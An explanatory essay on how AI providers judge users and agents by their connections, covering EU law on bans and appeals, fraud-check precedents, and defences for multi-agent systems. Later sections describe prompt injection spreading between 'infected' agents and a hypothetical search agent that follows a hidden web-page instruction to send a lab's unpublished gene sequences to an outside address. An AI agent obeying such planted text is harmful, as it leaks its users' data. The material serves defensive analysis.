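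Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned some kinds of "social scoring", meaning scores based on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics over time. Such a score may not lead to harmful treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The Act also imposes detailed duties on systems it classifies as high-risk.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's ban on social scoring applies to private companies as well as governments. Lawful creditworthiness checks and fraud detection fall outside the ban if they have a legitimate purpose, use relevant data and include proportionate safeguards. An AI provider's misuse monitor would probably fall outside it for similar reasons. The ban would be more likely to apply if the provider shared its scores with employers or landlords for use in unrelated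 contexts. Permanently barring a user because of a colleague's conduct might also be disproportionate to anything the user had done.

The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, which brings duties such as ensuring data quality, keeping records and providing human oversight. The Act as passed applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The credit-scoring entry expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

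The list does not include monitors that decide who may use a chatbot. A bank's model for deciding on a small loan therefore falls into a stricter category than a monitor that can cut a laboratory off from its main research tool. The category does not depend on how much a particular person loses, though lawmakers may have had good reasons to start with essential services such as credit.

### Which rules protect a suspended AI user

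A user who loses an account will usually look to the contract first. Providers' terms let them suspend accounts for misuse or to prevent harm. EU law gives consumers some protection against unfair terms, and a term that lets a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice is suspect unless there are serious grounds. Suspected help with a weapon would plainly be a serious ground, but it is much less clear that a shared address would be. These rules protect businesses less, and the contract may limit compensation to a few months' fees even for a customer who wins.

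Article 22 of the GDPR offers more protection, if its conditions apply. A ban may not significantly affect a casual user who can switch to another chatbot, but a researcher whose work depends on the model has a better argument that it does. The decision must also be solely automated, so the article would not apply if a person had meaningfully reviewed it. Anthropic told Belo, the suspended Argentine company, that staff had reviewed the signals.

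A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had made automated decisions when it deactivated some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The drivers had lost a source of income, so the effect on them was easier to prove than it would be for most chatbot users.

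Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information at their users' request, to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they suspend an account. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision and any use of automation. Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints for six months and forbids them to decide those complaints by automation alone.

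These duties may not apply to a chatbot, however. A provider that stores users' conversations and files arguably hosts them, but the Act was not designed for a service that writes its own answers. To count as an online platform, a service must also distribute users' information to the public, which an ordinary private chat does not do. A feature for publishing conversations or user-made chatbots would be more likely to qualify.

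The duty to explain also has a gap for guilt by association. Article 17 applies to restrictions imposed because information *provided by the user* is illegal or breaks the terms. Read literally, it covers a ban on the virologist for their own prohibited request, but not a ban imposed because a stranger made such a request from the same address. The duty would then be weakest for the people who most need an explanation. A court might read the article more broadly in light of the Act's purpose, so a provider should not rely on the gap.

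The table compares how these rules would apply to a ban based on a tie.

| Rule | What it could give the user | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law | Restored access or compensation | Broad powers to suspend accounts |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human review and a chance to contest the ban | The ban must be automated and have a significant effect |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A specific statement of reasons | The service must count as hosting, and the ban must concern the user's own information |
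| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A complaint that a person helps to decide | The service must be an online platform |

EU users can ask for a copy of their personal data even when Article 22 doesn't apply. The copy might reveal a risk label or a link to another account, subject to the other person's rights. The US has no general equivalent, and its adverse action notices apply to credit, so an American user may have little recourse beyond the contract and whatever appeal the provider offers.

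### Appeals to the provider

Anthropic and OpenAI both let banned users appeal, but an appeal is much less useful if the notice doesn't identify the rule or mention a connection, because the user has to guess what to disprove. Someone falsely linked to a reseller might defend their biology questions when a company invoice would have disproved the link.

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, but that number alone does not show how well its appeals work. The reversals would have corrected at most 37% of the mistakes if 1% of its 11.4 million bans were wrong, and at most 7% if 5% were wrong. To estimate how many were wrong, the company would need to review a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

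The figures also do not separate bans based on a user's conduct from bans based on a link. A provider could publish the number of appeals and reversals for each type of ban, and how long the appeals took. A high reversal rate for link-based bans would suggest that the evidence is weak, though a low rate might only mean that users could not tell what to appeal against. Reviewers should also be able to reject the link itself, because checking only whether the other account was banned would confirm a fact that the user never disputed.

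### Why fraud checks get more freedom

The law treats fraud detection more leniently than lending. The AI Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk entry for credit scoring, and the GDPR's preamble recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. US law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them for suspicious activity.

There are good reasons for the difference. Fraudsters lie, so a company cannot rely on what an applicant tells it. Revealing the evidence may also help a fraudster avoid detection. Fraud has victims who never agreed to the risk, whereas a lender chooses to risk its own money and can charge for that risk. A fraud investigator can often establish what happened, so a suspicion need not last.

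The main issue in a third British case, *Equifax Europe Limited and The Data Protection Registrar*, was how far this justifies looking at other people's records. The Data Protection Tribunal considered an exemption for preventing crime. Equifax argued that it had to search everyone at every applicant's address because it could not know in advance who was dishonest. A search might reveal, for instance, several applications from one house under slight variations of the same name.

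The tribunal heard that an industry database had helped identify about 7,000 frauds in 1990, while Equifax alone ran between 15 and 20 million searches a year. It held that the exemption applied case by case, so Equifax could search if someone attempted fraud, but could not use a few people's crimes to justify unfair searches of the honest majority.

This principle is attractive but hard to apply, because Equifax reasonably argued that it could not know who was dishonest until it looked. A company can partly solve this by waiting for some sign of fraud in the application before searching other people's records, but it will then miss frauds that only the applicant's connections would have revealed.

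The earlier invented example suggests how much an AI provider might lose by looking up ties only for flagged accounts. Of 1,000 misusers among a million users, 200 had a tie to a banned account and 600 triggered the content flag. The provider would examine the connections of 10,590 people instead of a million and, assuming the two signals are independent, would find 120 of the 200 misusers with ties.

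The other 80 misusers would remain undetected among about 4,945 innocent people who also had a tie but no flag. Only 1.6% of this group would be misusers, below the 2.5% at which a review became worthwhile in that example, so the provider would lose nothing by following the tribunal's approach. But if banning a misuser prevented more than about 156 units of harm, instead of 100, it would be worth reviewing the whole group.

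The reasons for leniency largely apply to scams, resale and distillation too, since these resemble fraud in most of these respects. A provider can reasonably compare payment cards and devices across accounts to find these activities, and keep some details of its methods secret.

The reasoning that permits fraud checks applies less clearly to dangerous biology. The possible victims are a stronger reason for caution than any financial loss, and someone planning an attack would lie about it. But a provider can rarely establish what a scientist intended, so a suspicion based on a contact may never be resolved. The law allows fraud checks partly because the suspicions behind them can be resolved. It would therefore allow a closer look at the virologist, or a short block on the most dangerous answers, much more readily than an indefinite ban.

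EU credit law makes a similar distinction. The preamble published by the Council of the European Union lists suspected fraudulent use as a possible reason to suspend a consumer's right to draw on an existing credit line, if the contract allows it and the reason is objectively justified. The suspicion concerns the use of that credit line, so a relative's fraud elsewhere would not be enough without evidence that it involved the consumer's account.

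## AI agents judged by the agents they work with

Many requests now come from AI agents that work for a person and take instructions from other agents. To judge such a request, a provider can look at who deployed the agent, which agents instruct it, which tools and messages it relies on, and who it has dealt with before. These ties can be stronger evidence than a friendship or a shared address, because reading one bad message can make an agent misbehave.

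### How misbehaviour spreads

Language models receive instructions and information as the same kind of text, so an attacker can hide an order in a web page or email. This is called prompt injection. An agent that reads the page or email may obey the order and repeat it to other agents. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-Guard*, call such agents "infected". After three rounds of messages, the success rate of attacks through tools was 30% higher when they defended a team only against the original attackers than when they also dealt with infected agents.

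They also state what they call a "guilt-by-association principle". Let A mean that an agent is infected, and B that it has had contact with an attacker or an infected agent. If infection spreads only through contact, an agent without such contact cannot be infected, so

P(A | B) = P(A) / P(B)

If 10% of agents are infected and half have had such contact, the probability of infection is 20% for that half and zero for the rest. Having no tie was far less reassuring in the earlier example of a provider with a million accounts. But if all the agents in a team talk to each other, they have all had contact with the bad one, so the tie does not help identify which are infected.

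The premise is also too strong in practice. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) notes that corrupted shared memory can influence agents that never encountered the attacker. An agent can also make a mistake on its own. Zhou and colleagues count an agent as infected if its answer was right at first and wrong later, so some of the agents they counted as infected may just have made a mistake.

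Copies of one model can share a fault without any contact. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, tried the same kind of tool attack on teams built from different models. In teams that passed messages along a chain, about 70% of agents running on Llama 3.1 70B behaved wrongly after three rounds, compared with 16% of those running on GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist better. If a trick works on one copy of a model, the provider has good reason to restrict or repair every copy, without implying that the people using them did anything wrong. Agreement among copies is also weak evidence, because a message that fools one will probably fool the others.

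### One compromised agent in a team of five

Suppose the virologist uses five agents, one each to search the literature, analyse data, write reports and order supplies, and one to coordinate the others. At 10:05 the search agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send the laboratory's unpublished gene sequences to an outside address. An hour later the provider catches the agent trying to send them. The provider could isolate every agent that exchanged messages with the search agent, or trace which agents received the instruction.

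| Agent | Contact with the search agent | Received the instruction? | Isolate every contact | Trace the messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Received a list of papers at 10:00 | No | Stopped | Keeps working |
| Analysis agent | Received a data summary at 10:10 | Yes | Stopped | Paused and checked |
| Ordering agent | Sent a question at 10:20 but got no reply | No | Stopped | Keeps working |
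| Writing agent | None | Yes, from the analysis agent | Keeps working | Paused and checked |

Isolating every contact stops two agents that never received the instruction but misses the writing agent, which received it. If the provider also isolated their contacts, it would catch the writing agent but shut down the whole team.

The trace shows which agents were exposed to the instruction, but an exposed agent may have ignored it, so the provider still has to check whether the analysis and writing agents tried to send the sequences. If they did not, the provider can delete the instruction from their memories and let them resume.

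Tracing requires good records, and the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording each message's sender, receiver, content, cited evidence and delegated task. Even with these records, a search for the attacker's exact words would fail if the analysis agent had paraphrased them. The survey lists tracking influence through summaries and paraphrases as an open problem. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) proposes splitting messages into individual claims and recording the history of each one. The records would also need to cover shared files and memory. Keeping such a detailed log of the virologist's unpublished work would reduce the virologist's privacy even if nothing went wrong.

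### How well tracing works

The best evidence on tracing comes from agents that write software and copy code from each other. Yu and Cui (2026), in *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, planted an unsafe change in one agent's program, let it spread through teams of three to seven agents, and tried to find the agent and program version where it began. Yu and Cui had dated old versions of the code, but no record of which agent had copied what.

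Their method inserts another agent's code into the faulty program and checks whether the program behaves the same on a fixed set of inputs. It then selects the earliest match and repeats the search from there, in case that agent also copied the code. The table compares the method with simpler ones on 158 cases.

| Method | Correct origin found |
|---|---|
| Choose among the agents with the most similar program text | 20.9% |
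| Blame the first agent to show the fault | 42.4% |
| Match behaviour without tracing further back | 77.2% |
| Match behaviour and trace further back | 96.8% |

Resemblance was weak evidence of a fault's source because agents rewrote the code they copied, and some developed the same fault independently. But the best method depended on complete records. In the 135 cases where the fault came from another agent, Yu and Cui removed the true source's files and ran the search again. The method identified a different agent as the source in 128 cases and found no outside source in only seven. A provider that can see only its own customers' agents may often lack the true source's files, because the attack could have started on another company's system.

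Digital signatures can prove which agent sent a message, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that a compromised agent can sign harmful messages too. If one agent rejects another's message and says the signature is invalid, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the sender supplied a bad signature or the receiver is lying.

When two agents have a dispute, *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) assigns blame to both. It proves that at least one of them is malicious, as long as the network delivers messages reliably. Over time, the malicious agent should collect more blame. For example, if it has a dispute with each of four honest partners, it gets four marks and each partner gets one. But if two agents deal only with each other, their records will always be equally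 bad, even if one of them is honest.

### Detecting bad agents from their messages

After each round of messages, G-Safeguard maps all communication between the agents as a network. Each node represents what one agent has said, and each link represents the messages between two agents. A graph neural network trained on labelled attacks then estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags so they can no longer influence the others.

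INFA-Guard, its 2026 successor, estimates separately how likely each agent is to be an attacker and how likely it is to be infected. It replaces suspected attackers with copies of an agent it classifies as safe, but leaves infected agents in place and removes the harmful parts of their replies. The table shows the share of agents that behaved wrongly after three rounds in randomly connected teams running on GPT-4o mini.

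| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, general knowledge questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Misleading prompts, school mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Malicious tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| False memories | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

These large improvements do not carry over to every model. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, G-Safeguard made tool attacks against teams running on Claude 3.5 Haiku more successful in all four network layouts.

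INFA-Guard also relies on association when it labels agents. Its training discourages it from labelling an agent infected if none of the agent's neighbours looks suspicious, which should reduce false alarms. But if an agent still looks infected despite having no suspicious neighbours, the system may relabel those neighbours as bad, so one mistake could lead it to flag innocent agents.

Neither paper's main results include a false-positive rate. Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard recognised attackers with over 80% accuracy in a test where agents played different roles. If it correctly classified 80% of both compromised and innocent agents, then in a team of eight with three attackers it would flag, on average, about 2.4 attackers and one innocent agent. If only one agent in 1,000 were compromised, about 0.4% of flagged agents would actually be compromised.

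*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judges messages instead of agents. Before any agent receives a message, the system simulates how it would affect the team, and blocks it if the result differs too much from normal communication. If someone has tampered with a message between two honest agents, the system has the sender rewrite it. On average across four kinds of attack, 5.4% of attacks succeeded against SAIGuard, compared with 17.4% against G-Safeguard. Teams using SAIGuard also got more of their tasks right.

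In one test with false memories, SAIGuard caught 99% of hazardous messages with a precision of 98.4%. If three in eight messages were hazardous, as in the usual set-up of three attacks on eight agents, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless ones. At the same error rates, if only one message in 1,000 were hazardous, about one flagged message in eleven would be hazardous. That may be tolerable when a false alarm only means rewriting a message, but it would be a poor basis for banning the sender.

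These tests also provide little evidence about ordinary faults. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that researchers have evaluated such detectors on deliberate attacks, not on agents that fail for reasons such as outdated information.

### Identifiers for agents

Records of past behaviour are useful only if others can recognise the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The identifier could link to the system's documentation, past incidents, and any agents that created the instance or that it created.

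Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent creates several others, perhaps with different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. No single company would see the whole operation, but investigators could use the agents' identifiers to trace each caller back to the original agent and its user. They would not have to guess from shared addresses that the callers had the same operator. This works only if the scammer's agents carry identifiers, so Chan and colleagues suggest that phone companies could require one before connecting a call.

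Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add "identity binding", which connects an agent to a legally responsible person or company. A trusted intermediary could keep this connection private and reveal it only when someone needs to seek redress. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype in which AI systems that contribute to research have public profiles that name the underlying model, its version and the human operator.

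Independent bodies could also certify that an agent has certain safeguards, but a certificate can mislead. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a well-known privacy certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one, perhaps because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from being certified.

### Reputations that agents can buy or inherit

ERC-8004, an open standard launched in January 2026, lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and lets others review the agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined over 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 reviews on three blockchains for signs of Sybil attacks, in which one actor poses as many.

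| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who appeared to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviewed agents left with no valid reviews once those were removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Removing suspicious reviews also judges agents by their connections. An honest agent could lose its whole record because its reviewers looked coordinated, and a competitor could ruin it for less than six cents.

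Agents can also manipulate rankings based on how often they use each other. In simulations for *Internet 3.0* (2025), groups of five to ten agents rose in such a ranking by calling one another. Relatively few people may be behind a large number of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

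Collusion becomes more expensive if each buyer relies on its own trusted contacts. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) rates a service provider by the chains of past payments that connect it to agents the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks, manipulating these ratings cost about 20% of the buyers' total spending and was around 23 times harder than manipulating a standard rating system. However, an honest newcomer has no such chain and may never get one if buyers avoid unknown agents. If buyers trust newcomers instead, a bad agent can start again under a new name.

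A newcomer could instead leave a deposit that it forfeits if it misbehaves, as *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests. This requires no history but favours people with money to set aside. The newcomer could also be judged by the reputation of its developer or customer, which is reasonable if that party controls the agent's behaviour. But if one customer of a large developer tells its agent to commit fraud, the developer's good reputation is little evidence about that agent, and the fraud is little reason to distrust the developer's other customers.

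Even an agent's own record can be out of date. ERC-8004 identities can be transferred, so someone who buys an agent's identity also gets its good reviews. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that traditional reputation systems assume stable identities and do not directly address what happens when someone replaces an agent's code. A reputation should therefore count for less when the agent's owner, model or instructions change.

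### Who pays when an agent is cut off

Even if an agent has no claim to fair treatment, the person it works for does. If the provider stops the ordering agent for once sending the search agent a question, the virologist may miss a delivery and lose a week's cell cultures. Shi and colleagues point out that isolating an agent does the most damage when others depend on it. Stopping the coordinator could halt the whole team's work.

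Agents have one advantage over people here, because a provider can often replace them quickly. Suppose that stopping an infected agent prevents 20 units of harm. If the virologist immediately gets a clean replacement, stopping an innocent agent might do 1 unit of harm. Under the earlier rule for acting on a probability, the provider should then stop the agent when the probability of infection exceeds 1 / 21, or about 5%. If there is no replacement and stopping an innocent agent does the virologist 50 units of harm, the threshold is 50 / 70, or about 71%. The 20% probability based on contact in the earlier example would therefore justify stopping the agent only if the virologist gets a replacement.

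The provider should be more cautious about recording the incident against the virologist. Chan and colleagues' identifiers could link an incident to one instance, to a user or to every version of a system, and this choice determines who bears the consequences. If a poisoned web page misled the search agent, the incident should be recorded against that instance. It should count against the virologist only if they caused the problem or ignored warnings about it, and against the model if other copies are likely to be misled in the same way. Treating the virologist as a risk only because someone attacked their agent would be guilt by association.

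Identifiers can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker could pass off a malicious agent as someone else's, and that innocent users may lack the money or expertise to prove the agent isn't theirs. They also warn that services requiring identifiers could lock out people who run their own agents, unless they can easily get one.

An agent that loses access to one service may try another, so its owner might not notice the problem for weeks. The provider should therefore notify the responsible person directly and identify the message that caused the suspicion. The virologist could then look for it in their own agents' logs, which is much easier than disproving a link to a stranger.
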